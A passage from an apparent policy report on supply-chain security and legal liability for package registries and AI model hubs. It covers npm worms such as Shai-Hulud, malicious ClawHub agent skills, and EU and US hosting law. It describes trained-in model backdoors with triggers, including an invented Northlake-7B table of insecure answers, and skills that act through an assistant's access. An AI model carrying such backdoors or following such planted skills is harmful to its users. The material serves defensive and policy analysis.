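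A second team, in *One Detector Fits All* (2025), ran a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages for 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, few enough for one person to check easily. The static scanners that Ali and Case tried on AI models did far worse, with only 1.4% of their alarms correct. This may be partly because harmless pickle files need to do things that look dangerous more often than harmless packages do.

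PyPI has a formal channel for reporting malicious uploads and can quarantine a project, but this limits the damage only after someone makes a report. When attackers compromised LiteLLM, a popular library for calling language models, users downloaded the malicious versions 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined the project.

Removing a package from a registry doesn't remove copies of it elsewhere. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes 219 malicious packages that researchers reported to PyPI. PyPI removed all of them, but they had already been downloaded 39,420 times. The researchers also found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, which are sites that copy the registry's contents.

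Registries have begun to share their findings. OpenSSF maintains a public database of malicious packages, and since October 2026 GitHub has used it in the alerts it sends developers. The alerts cover eight package ecosystems, according to OpenSSF. A shared list of tampered model files could work similarly.

### Two-factor login and trusted publishing

Many attackers hijack a popular package instead of creating their own. GitHub (2021) described takeovers of three npm packages, ua-parser-js, coa and rc, and noted that some hijacked accounts lacked two-factor login. PyPI has required two-factor login since the start of 2024. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of its active users had a form that resists phishing, such as a hardware key, which won't work on a fake site.

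Two-factor login protects a person who logs in, but most large projects publish from an automated build system, which can't type in a code. The usual solution was to store an access token on the build system. The token is a long password that may stay valid for years, and anyone who steals it can publish without the second factor.

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. A maintainer tells the registry once which code repository and build process may publish the package. At each release, the build system proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential. PyPI introduced this in April 2023 and npm followed in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*.

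By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 of PyPI's nearly 640,000 projects (about 8%) used trusted publishing, and they accounted for more than 20% of file uploads. 17% of uploads carried an attestation, a signed statement of which repository and build process produced the file. The two shares of uploads are close because the standard GitHub tool for trusted publishing automatically produces attestations using Sigstore. By comparison, fewer than 2% of Hugging Face models had signed commits.

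### The Shai-Hulud worm

On 14 September 2025 GitHub learned of a worm, a program that spreads by itself, on npm. Its makers named it Shai-Hulud after the sandworms in the novel *Dune*. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes how it spread:

1. A developer installed an infected package, and the package's install script ran automatically.
2. The script searched the computer for passwords and tokens, then posted them in a new public GitHub repository under the victim's own account.
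3. If it found an npm token, it logged in as the developer and looked up the developer's other packages.
4. It added itself to those packages and published them as new versions, which infected the next developers.

GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the Shai-Hulud worm. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* puts the number of affected packages at over 700. PyPI reported that the attackers had not exploited its registry.

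GitHub then announced that npm would accept only three ways of publishing: by hand with two-factor login, with a token that expires after seven days, or through trusted publishing. It planned to phase out the old long-lived tokens because a sudden change would have broken many projects' release processes.

In the second wave, attackers uploaded infected packages between 21 and 23 November, according to Wiz, shortly before npm was due to revoke the old tokens on 9 December. Aikido, a security company that tracked both waves, thinks the attackers wanted to strike again while many projects still used the old tokens. BeyondMachines reports more than 350 hijacked accounts and, depending on the source, between 492 and 1,000 infected packages.

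This version ran before installation had finished and could infect up to 100 packages per victim instead of 20, according to Corgea. It could also destroy a victim's files. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports that the worm exposed about 400,000 secrets in 30,000 repositories, and that a week later over 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked. Removing the packages had not revoked those tokens. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can save stolen tokens and attack again weeks or months later.

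### Axios and the changes that followed

On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two infected versions of axios, a package with 101 million weekly downloads (Willison, 2026). Both installed a program that gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer. The first appeared at 00:21 UTC and both were gone by 03:15, according to VPNCentral's *Axios npm compromise traced to targeted social engineering attack, maintainer says*.

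Axios already had two of the recommended protections. Datadog Security Labs found that the maintainer had turned on two-factor login and had set up trusted publishing for the current series of versions. The older series still used a long-lived token. The United Nations University explains that npm uses the token whenever a project has both, so trusted publishing protected neither series.

Deleting the token would have closed the easiest route, but it might not have been enough, because the attacker controlled the maintainer's computer and could have looked for another. Blocking install scripts would have stopped the malware on users' machines, since it arrived in a second package that ran one. The attacker had prepared about 18 hours ahead so that this package would not look brand new to scanners.

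Weeks later a new version of the worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, got around trusted publishing. It read the short-lived credentials from a build machine's memory while they were still valid, as Trent (2026) describes in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*. By mid-May it had infected more than 170 npm packages, including some from the AI company Mistral, and a few on PyPI. The same month, attackers used one hijacked account to publish 639 malicious versions in an hour.

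GitHub made a series of changes that year:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| May | Staged publishing: each new version waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login | No |
| June | Important accounts can't publish for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code | Yes |
| July | The new version of the npm program asks before it runs install scripts | Yes |
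| July | Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, waits three days before it proposes a new version | Yes, except for security fixes |
| July | npm scans packages before anyone can install them | Yes |
| October | Companies can block known malware and brand-new versions | No |

*Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (GitHub, 2026) covers the first of these, and GitHub's July summary covers most of the others. *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (Zorz, 2026) is the source for the October change.

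Staged publishing is probably the strongest protection, because a thief who has only the build system's credentials can't release anything, but it is optional. InfoQ (2026) observes that npm applies its moderate protections automatically, while adoption of the strongest ones is uneven. It adds that many practitioners have asked for author-signed packages, but that npm has declined to require them for a decade for fear of deterring contributors.

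### The attacks since July

ChainDrop, another descendant of Shai-Hulud, spread through npm on 4 August despite these defences. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) counts 444 infected packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) mentions over 1,300 versions. The affected packages together have two billion installs a month, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026).

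The attacker had taken over the GitHub account of a maintainer whose packages include keyv, a tool for storing data. They added the worm to the source code and started the project's normal release process, which used trusted publishing, so the infected versions had genuine attestations. An attestation shows which source code went into a package, but not whether the real maintainer approved it. Automated publishing on Hugging Face has the same weakness.

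npm took about 100 minutes to withdraw the infected version of keyv. At the package's usual rate of 154 million downloads a week, that is time for about 1.5 million downloads, though many would have been of older versions. By that evening npm had dealt with all 11 packages from the first stage, but at least two of those infected later were still available.

Staged publishing would probably have stopped the first stage, because controlling a GitHub account doesn't give an attacker the second factor for npm. It would also have stopped the worm from using stolen credentials to publish 433 more packages in the second stage, if the owners of those packages had turned on staged publishing. The new default for install scripts should have helped too, since an install script started the worm. But npm had changed that default less than four weeks earlier, and it protects only people who have installed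 the new program. The attacker had also bypassed npm by planting files in the project's repository that started the worm when someone opened the repository in a popular code editor or in Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

npm's scan of packages before release has a mixed record. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the scan usually delays a package by about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. GitHub announced the scan a week before ChainDrop and may still have been introducing it at the time.

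Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that in September the scan missed four packages containing exactly the same malicious file as the May attack. This was a much easier case, because the file's hash had been public for months and a simple comparison would have caught it. In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes the scan but doubts that running it before publication will help much, because npm's existing technology had left hundreds of malicious packages online each day.

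GitHub has a person confirm each detection before blocking a package on npm, because with 30,000 uploads a day, automatic blocking with a 1% false alarm rate would hold up about 300 legitimate releases daily.

Defenders did better against an attack in October. Someone added a related worm to Tensorlake, a package for running AI agents in isolation, and the project's release process again published the infected version with a valid attestation. Trent reports that researchers flagged it within minutes and npm removed it. Tensorlake has only about 12,000 weekly downloads, so the researchers were evidently watching small packages too.

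A three-day wait before updating would have protected users from the axios, ChainDrop and Tensorlake attacks, because outside companies noticed each one within hours. These companies scan new releases themselves, so the delay works even if every user waits. Model users could do the same with almost no inconvenience, since few people need a new fine-tune on the day it appears. A delay wouldn't have helped against the eight npm packages that went unnoticed for up to three years, and a trained-in backdoor would probably also take a long time to detect.

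### ClawHub, a registry with almost no checks

ClawHub, a new registry, started without these protections. It distributes skills, which are small add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

In early February 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills, with help from an OpenClaw assistant, and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 came from one campaign. These skills looked like useful tools, such as a video summariser, but their instructions included installing a "prerequisite" that was really a password stealer for Macs. A malicious skill can also act through the assistant because, as Unit 42 explains, it can use any file or account that the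 assistant can.

OpenClaw's creator responded by letting users report skills, according to Secure Blink. Reporting could not help anyone who had already run the fake prerequisite. By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, including fake security scanners. The malicious share had fallen to under 8%, but the number of malicious skills had more than doubled in two weeks.

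VPNCentral reports that researchers traced 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. The total of 1,184 is higher than Koi's, perhaps because the researchers counted differently. Either way, a simple limit on uploads from new accounts would have slowed the campaign. The account-age rule achieved little because an attacker only has to wait a week.

ClawHub was tiny compared with Hugging Face, but a far higher share of its uploads was malicious. A rule that applied only to hubs with many uploads would not have covered it.

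### Who pays for registry security

npm belongs to GitHub and so to Microsoft, which can pay for scanners and staff. PyPI relies on sponsors, donated services and volunteers. The company Fastly donates much of the infrastructure that delivers its packages, and Google's open-source security team worked with Trail of Bits to build its attestations. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI has one full-time safety employee, Mike Fiedler, who works with a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters.

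PyPI's small team handled five or six malware reports a day in 2025, most of them within hours. Responding quickly to good reports is therefore affordable even for a charity, and certainly for Hugging Face. Finding the malware takes more work, much of which universities and security companies do for PyPI for free. The companies could stop or switch to a more popular target, and they might not take an interest in a small model hub.

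PyPI's other work also slowed when it had too few people. Requests to take over or reclaim a project name once had a nine-month backlog. In 2025 PyPI handled more than 500 of them and cut the average wait for a first review to under a week. A model hub required to hear appeals would need staff for similar work, which scanners can't do.

### Graded security levels

In February 2024, OpenSSF and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024), a framework for grading the security of registries. It first sorts registries by type, since some measures make sense only for certain types. It then sets levels from 0 (very little security) to 3 (advanced) in four areas: how users prove their identity, what each account may do, the registry's general capabilities, and the program people use to install packages.

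The top level requires two-factor login for every maintainer, and the login must resist phishing for critical packages, according to Help Net Security's *Securing software repositories leads to better OSS security*. OpenSSF calls this level more of an aspiration, especially for smaller registries. Vulners quotes OpenSSF as arguing that demands must fit a registry's resources. OpenSSF also argues that even a written policy for recovering lost accounts can bring real improvements. CISA describes the levels as voluntary.

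A regulator could adapt this approach to model hubs by requiring the basic level from all of them and higher levels from those with more users or money. The area covering installation programs would suit Hugging Face well, because the company also makes the software that loads models. A version for hubs would need new items for model formats, chat templates and testing weights.

The main weakness of such levels is that they measure which features a registry has, not how well those features work. npm could have met a requirement for malware scanning in September while its scanner missed a file whose hash was already public. A hub's grade could also depend on results, such as how quickly it acts on reports (a figure PyPI already publishes) and how many planted test files its scanner catches.

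## When the law holds a host responsible for users' uploads

Many legal systems give hosts a safe harbour, a rule that protects them from liability for users' uploads, often on conditions. The protection exists because a hub that had to compensate everyone harmed by a user's upload would have to inspect every file or turn strangers away. It is often conditional because, if hubs never had to compensate anyone, many victims would have nobody to sue. People who upload malware rarely give their real names.

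The law usually protects a host from liability for an illegal upload only if the host acts quickly once it knows about it. Van de Kerkhof, in *To Host or Not to Host*, traces the EU's version of this rule to the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The EU applies the rule to all illegal content. The United States mostly confines it to copyright, and for many other harms it protects hosts even after they learn of the upload.

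### What EU law requires of a hub

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to hosts anywhere in the world that have a significant number of EU users or target the EU. It covers services "normally provided for remuneration", so a hub that volunteers run for free might fall outside it. A commercial hub counts as a host because it stores users' files, and as an "online platform", which has extra duties, because it also distributes those files to the public. Gated models count as public if the hub automatically admits everyone who registers, but not if a person decides on each request.

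These are the main provisions for a hub, in the text published by the Council of the EU:

| Article | Rule | Applies to small firms? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it removes or blocks the content quickly after finding out | Yes |
| 7 | Voluntary checks don't by themselves cost a host this protection | Yes |
| 8 | Nobody may impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store | Yes |
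| 16 | Hosts must let anyone report illegal content, and must decide on reports promptly and carefully | Yes |
| 17 | Hosts must give uploaders reasons for a restriction | Yes |
| 20 | Uploaders and reporters can appeal to the platform, free of charge, for at least six months | No |
| 22 | Platforms must give priority to reports from approved experts | No |

A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. A parent company's staff usually count too, so Kaggle couldn't claim the exemption while Google owns it. An independent start-up could claim it, but would still have to accept reports and explain its removals.

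A hub that deletes a model, quarantines it or lowers it in search results must give the uploader an explanation by the time the restriction starts, including whether software detected the problem. Unless it is a small firm, the hub must also have qualified staff supervise decisions on appeal, so it can't leave the whole process to a scanner.

Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, a national authority can give "trusted flagger" status to an organisation that has expertise in illegal content, reports it accurately and is independent of all online platforms. The status could suit the security companies that find most malicious models, but JFrog and Protect AI may not count as independent because both supply scanners to Hugging Face. A university team or a public cybersecurity agency would find it easier to qualify.

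Article 7 is meant to keep hosts from avoiding malware checks for fear of losing their protection. But anything a hub finds through its own checks can still count as knowledge. Suppose a scanner marks a file "Unsafe" and the hub leaves it online with a warning. A victim could argue that the hub knew the file was malicious. The hub could answer that most such alarms are false, so an unreviewed alarm shows only that the file might be malicious. That answer would no longer work once an employee had confirmed the alarm.

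Article 8 would probably prevent a member state from ordering Hugging Face to search every upload for illegal files, but it doesn't prevent orders about particular files. In a 2019 case against Facebook, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that such an order can extend to identical copies. A court could therefore probably have ordered Ollama to block every file with the same hash as the timdedid model, since comparing hashes requires no judgement about what a file does. The Act also leaves in place the EU's product safety legislation, which could impose other duties.

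### Whether a tampered model is illegal content

The protection in Article 6 and the duty to act on reports both concern "illegal content", which the Act defines as any information that, in itself or through a related activity, breaches EU law or a member state's law that is compatible with EU law. The definition covers information in any form, so a weights file can qualify just as a web page can.

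Most malware fits the definition. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentionally distributing programs designed mainly to attack computer systems, if the distributor means them to be used that way. The script in the fake Privacy Filter would clearly qualify. A researcher's test file that only prints a message probably wouldn't, because it attacks nothing and its author doesn't intend an attack.

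For a trained-in backdoor, the answer depends on what the backdoor does:

| Hidden behaviour | Likely legal position | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent sends the user's files to a stranger | Probably illegal, like other tools for stealing data | The trigger and a record of the agent's actions |
| A chatbot directs customers to a fake payment site | Probably illegal as part of a fraud | The trigger and proof that the site is fraudulent |
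| A coding model adds security holes | Uncertain without evidence of intent | The trigger, results with and without it, and a link to the uploader |
| A chatbot quietly favours one company's products | Possibly a breach of consumer law if the company arranged it | The trigger and evidence of a commercial arrangement |
| A chatbot slants its answers on a political subject | Often legal, even if users would object | Evidence of some specific offence |

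If a model was trained on illegal material and reproduces it in response to a simple prompt, Gorwa and Veale see little reason to treat the model differently from a compressed file containing that material. On this view, whether a hub hosts the material depends partly on how easily users can get it out. This reasoning also bears on backdoors. A backdoor's harmful reply is almost impossible to get out while the trigger is secret, but once someone publishes the trigger, anyone can produce the reply, and it becomes easier to argue that the hub is hosting it.

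### What a report has to show

Under Article 16, a report gives a host actual knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination". The host must let people submit an explanation, the exact location of the content, their name and email address, and a statement that they believe the report is accurate. Knowing in general that some uploads are malicious isn't enough, so having read about the Mir2k files doesn't remove Hugging Face's protection for an undiscovered trojan.

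For malware, a good report can simply point to the relevant lines of a script. A report of a backdoor needs an experiment that the hub can repeat. Suppose a researcher tests an altered version of the fictional Northlake-7B and reports the exact version, the settings and these invented results:

| Model | Insecure answers without the phrase | Insecure answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Northlake-7B, the original | 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
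| The altered version | 1 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The hub could repeat this in an afternoon on an isolated machine. If the insecure code always sends data to a server that the uploader controls, the purpose is fairly obvious and the hub probably has actual knowledge. If the code is just weak, the hub has learned that the model is dangerous but not that it is illegal. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote weaker code for Tibetan customers, but CrowdStrike thought this was probably unintended. A report that gives only a scanner's score, with no trigger or harmful output, would establish even less.

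Article 6 also covers a broader kind of knowledge, which is awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent. Van de Kerkhof explains that such awareness can expose a host to claims for damages, whereas actual knowledge can also expose it to criminal liability. A hub that ignored the Northlake results and a dozen complaints from users might therefore have to pay compensation without having committed a crime.

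A hub can keep its legal protection even after receiving convincing evidence of a backdoor, because nobody can show that the backdoor is illegal. The rules on illegal content don't require the hub to remove the model, but it can do so under its own rules. Hugging Face's ban on malicious code, for example, is broad enough to cover many such cases.

### When a host stops being neutral

The exemption protects only hosts that play a neutral role. According to Van de Kerkhof, the Court of Justice has held that a host can remain neutral while charging for its service (*Google France*) and while indexing, searching and recommending users' content (*YouTube/Cyando*). But the court also held that a marketplace gives up its neutral position if it helps sellers optimise the presentation of their offers (*L'Oréal v eBay*).

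A hub is therefore unlikely to lose its protection for running an ordinary search page or trending list, even when the list promotes malware, as it did with the fake Privacy Filter. Helping a developer write a model card and plan a launch would be riskier. The exemption also doesn't cover information the host provides. That could include compressed versions of popular models that a hub makes for its users, because a court might treat the compressed files as the hub's own.

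Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would raise a similar problem. The exemption doesn't cover uploads by anyone acting under the host's authority or control. As the parent company, Nvidia would control Hugging Face rather than be controlled by it, so the wording doesn't quite fit Nvidia's uploads. A court might still be reluctant to treat the two companies as unrelated.

In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU limited the exemption in a different way in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). In 2018 an unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classified advertising site run by Russmedia. It falsely stated that a woman offered sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, a second court ruled for the company,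 and a third asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

The court held that Russmedia shared responsibility for the personal data in its users' advertisements, because the advertisements reached the public only through its site. The site must therefore identify advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them, check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent, and take measures against copying. These duties come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the site cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid them.

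Lawyers disagree about how new the *Russmedia* ruling is. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls it a departure from long-standing case law that introduces strict monitoring before publication. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* expects large practical effects but describes the ruling as a consistent combination of established principles, with no fundamentally new ones. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) concludes that the ruling and two later ones, *Coyote System* and *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, together significantly narrow the exemption.

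The *Russmedia* ruling matters more for datasets than for tampered models. A hub that publishes a user's collection of patient records could be in much the same position as the Romanian site. The fake Qwen2 models contained no sensitive personal data, so a check for it would have found nothing. Stolen passwords are personal data, but they aren't in the specially protected categories, such as health and sexual orientation, that trigger the check before publication. But the ruling shows that Article 8 offers less protection than it seems to, because a different law can impose a duty to check uploads in advance.

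Van de Kerkhof would go further and deny the exemption to hosts that neglect their other duties, for example by running a poor reporting system. This would give hosts a stronger reason to handle reports well, but most lawyers today don't read the Act this way. MediaLaws' *Platform responsibility under the DSA and the OSA* (2026) explains that the exemption doesn't depend on these duties, so a host can break the rules on reports and still be immune from claims over the content. A regulator can fine the host up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for the breach.

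### Section 230 in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In 1997 a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that this protection continues after the service receives a complaint. American law therefore has no general equivalent of Article 6's duty to act once a host knows about illegal content. Section 230 doesn't protect a company from federal criminal charges, but a hub that was only slow to act would rarely have the intent that computer crime laws require.

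*Diep v. Apple* (2024) comes closest to the case of a tampered model. It was decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In March 2021, Hadona Diep downloaded Toast Plus from Apple's App Store, believing it was a version of Toast Wallet, a genuine cryptocurrency app. Diep entered a private key, and the cryptocurrency disappeared. The claimed losses were $5,000 for Diep and $500,000 for a second victim, Ryumei Nagao (Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things*).

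The court treated Toast Plus as information provided by another party, although it was a working program. It rejected the negligence, computer crime and wiretapping claims because they were based on Apple approving the app or failing to monitor or remove it. The court considered these publishing decisions, which Section 230 protects. It also rejected claims that Apple had broken state data security laws, but left open whether such claims must always fail.

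That last point matters for hacked accounts. If an attacker uploads a malicious model from a new account, the case looks like Diep's. If the attacker gets into an existing account because the hub stored access tokens carelessly, the victims could blame the hub's own security rather than its decision to publish a file. *Diep* leaves room for that argument, but no part of the decision binds later courts.

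### Whether weights count as someone else's information

*Diep* makes it likely that Section 230 covers a Python script or a chat template, since both are closer to ordinary text than an app is. The same reasoning could also extend to weights, which are data that an uploader made and the hub stores. A court that accepts a compiled program as "information" has little reason to reject a file of numbers. But courts don't appear to have decided whether Section 230 covers weights, and a judge could focus more on what a model does than on what its file contains.

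The argument is weaker when the hub runs the model itself. If a visitor types a question into a model's page and the hub's servers produce a harmful answer, neither the uploader nor the visitor wrote it, so a court would have to decide whether the hub helped create it. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) describes the same difficulty in EU law, where chatbots don't fit the category of hosts well because the user provides only the prompt and the service generates the rest. A hub could therefore be protected from liability when someone downloads a backdoored model but not when someone uses the same model in the browser.

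### Claims that survive

Three of Diep's claims survived Section 230 because they concerned Apple's own statements. The plaintiffs, Diep and Nagao, cited promises that the App Store was "a safe and trusted place" and that Apple held every app to the highest standards of privacy and security, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Ninth Circuit held that Apple is responsible for such statements and can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for false ones. The claims still fell short because the complaint didn't explain why the statements would mislead a reasonable customer or how the plaintiffs had relied on them, so the court gave them a chance to rewrite it.

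For hubs, the obvious equivalent is a scan result. Someone who read the "Safe" label on one of Digregorio and colleagues' exploits and then loaded the file could argue that the hub's own statement was false, but Hugging Face could point to its disclaimers. Many victims also couldn't show they relied on the label, because their software never displayed it when downloading the model.

As a side effect, this rule makes a hub that promises nothing safer from lawsuits than one that scans carefully and advertises it. Precise labels reduce this problem, because a statement like "ClamAV found no known malware in this version" can be true even if the file later turns out to be malicious.

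Courts have let several other kinds of claim proceed:

- **A personal promise.** In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), an employee had promised a woman that the company would remove fake profiles of her. The Ninth Circuit let her sue over the broken promise, though not over the profiles themselves.
- **A failure to warn.** In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a company had learned from an outside source that two men were using its networking site to find victims. The Ninth Circuit let a victim sue because the company could have warned users without changing any posts. A warning about a particular upload is closer to a publishing decision, so a hub would have a better defence.
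- **A poor reporting system.** In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit let two victims of child sexual abuse sue Twitter, now X, over the design of its reporting tools and its delay in notifying the national clearinghouse. It rejected their claims over the failure to remove the material. Hugging Face's reporting menu has no option for malware, but a court might not extend a ruling about child abuse images to it.
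- **Processing payments.** In September 2025 a federal judge in California allowed claims that Apple had handled payments for illegal casino games. In the appeal, Apple (2026) filed its main brief in April. Most models are free to download, so this would matter mainly where a hub charges people to run them.

### Wrongful blocking

A hub also needs protection from uploaders whose models it removes. Section 230 protects services that restrict material in good faith because they consider it objectionable, and services that give others the technical means to do so. Removing a model from the hub's own pages is also the kind of publishing decision that the court protected in *Diep*.

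The main limit comes from *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*, a dispute between two security companies. Malwarebytes' software flagged Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted and blocked them on customers' computers. Enigma sued, claiming that Malwarebytes was trying to harm a competitor. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 doesn't protect blocking done for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023 it also let Enigma pursue a false advertising claim, because calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" is a factual statement that can be proved wrong. It rejected the same argument about "potentially unwanted", which is more a matter of opinion.

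A hub that takes down an upload is in a stronger position than Malwarebytes, which blocked programs on other people's machines. But a shared list of hashes that stops users' software from loading a model would work much as Malwarebytes' product did. If Nvidia owned Hugging Face and the hub blocked a rival chipmaker's model, the rival could accuse the hub of blocking a competitor, as Enigma accused Malwarebytes. The hub's best defence would be written evidence of what the file does, gathered before the block.

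### A ten-day delay under both systems

Suppose a researcher sends a hub a report on 1 March. The report identifies one version of a model and quotes the lines of its Python code that send saved passwords to an outside server. An employee could confirm this in a few minutes, but the hub doesn't disable the model until 11 March. On 8 March, one user in Madrid and another in San Francisco download and run the model, and each loses $20,000. A user in Lisbon had already downloaded it on 27 February.

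In the EU, the report probably gave the hub actual knowledge on the day it arrived. The Act sets no deadline for acting "expeditiously", but ten days would be hard to defend when Hugging Face disabled the Malspark models within about a day. The hub would probably lose its exemption from liability for the Madrid user's loss. Losing the exemption only removes a defence, so the user would still have to show that national law makes the hub liable, for example for negligence, and that the delay caused the loss. Causation is easy to show here, since a removal on 2 March would have prevented the download.

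The Lisbon user is in a worse position because they downloaded the model before the hub knew anything. A warning could still have helped if the attacker didn't use the stolen passwords until 9 March, but Article 6 requires the hub only to remove the file or block access to it, not to warn people who already have a copy.

The San Francisco user would probably lose a negligence claim, because it would rest on the hub's failure to remove someone else's upload. Neither the report nor a ten-month delay would change that. The user would need to base the claim on something the hub itself had said or done. It would help if the user had seen a page that still read "Safe" on 8 March, or if the hub had publicly promised to disable confirmed malware within a day. A private promise to the researcher probably wouldn't help, because the user never knew about it.

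If the report had instead alleged a trained-in backdoor and given a trigger but no sign of who benefited, little would change in the United States. In the EU, the hub could argue that it spent the ten days repeating the experiment and looking for evidence of a crime, and that it had no actual knowledge until it finished. A court might accept this if the hub could produce its test results, but would be less sympathetic if nobody had opened the report.

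### The gap between platform law and AI law

Gorwa and Veale argued in early 2024 that hubs fall between the EU's two main sets of rules. The Digital Services Act reserves its most demanding duties, such as yearly assessments of their risks, for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, which is much more widely used than most hubs, reported only 11 to 12 million EU users in August 2023. User counts also understate hubs' importance, because hubs affect the public through a much smaller number of developers. One company can download a model once and offer it to millions of customers.

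The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, fails to cover hubs for a different reason. Gorwa and Veale point out that it focuses on those who develop or use AI systems, and a hub does neither when it stores someone else's model.

The Digital Services Act has closed part of this gap. Since it took full effect in February 2024, hubs have had to handle reports, explain removals and, unless they are small, hear appeals. Gorwa and Veale had already noted that the Act's general rules would cover hubs, and that regulators and pressure groups had not yet paid them sustained attention. The second point is no longer quite true. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading image tools on the hub would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt.

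*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the European Commission's latest additions to its list of the largest services were ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit, in August 2026. With 18 million users worldwide, Hugging Face is probably well below the threshold for that list, although the Act also counts visitors without an account. National authorities supervise platforms below the threshold, and the Act does not require those platforms to look for tampered models before someone reports one.

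A Verfassungsblog post describes a related gap in the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage serious risks, but those duties apply to the model before others build it into their products. If someone later copies such a model, adds a backdoor and uploads it under a similar name, the original developer's precautions do little to protect people who download the copy. Gorwa and Veale suggested that the Act might treat a hub as a "distributor", a role from product law with duties to check what one supplies, but warned that this would conflict with the hosting exemption.

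## Whether product and cybersecurity law treats a hub as a distributor

In product law, a distributor is a business other than the maker or importer that makes a product available on the market, such as a shop that sells toasters. Hosting law mostly lets a platform wait for a report of a problem before acting. If a hub were a distributor, it would have to check a product before supplying it, stop supplying it if it seemed unsafe, and sometimes pay for the harm the product caused.

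EU product laws cover anything supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, so Hugging Face can't avoid being classed as a distributor just because its downloads cost nothing. It would have to argue that storing a file someone else uploaded isn't the same as supplying it.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, include an example in which a company that uploads its model to another company's repository is the provider. Hugging Face seems to share this view. MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025) describes a compliance guide, written with the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, for people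 who develop or fine-tune models.

A hub that only stores weights isn't a distributor under the EU AI Act. A distributor is someone who makes an AI system available, and the Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. The distributor's duties also apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A distributor must check that such a system carries the CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules, and must withhold the system if it appears to break those rules.

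Hugging Face's Spaces are a harder case, because they are complete applications. If someone published a CV-ranking tool there, a regulator could argue that Hugging Face was distributing a high-risk system. The Act exempts many open-source systems, but not high-risk ones. Hugging Face could reply that it only hosts the tool, and the Act leaves the hosting exemption in place.

This question will not become pressing for another year, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules that were due to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for one of these rules, and the distributor's duties follow the same timetable.

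Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. Those who publish their models under an open licence don't have to prepare technical documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

These duties would rarely apply to someone who tampers with a model. Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, and an attacker who plants a backdoor with 10 million tokens:

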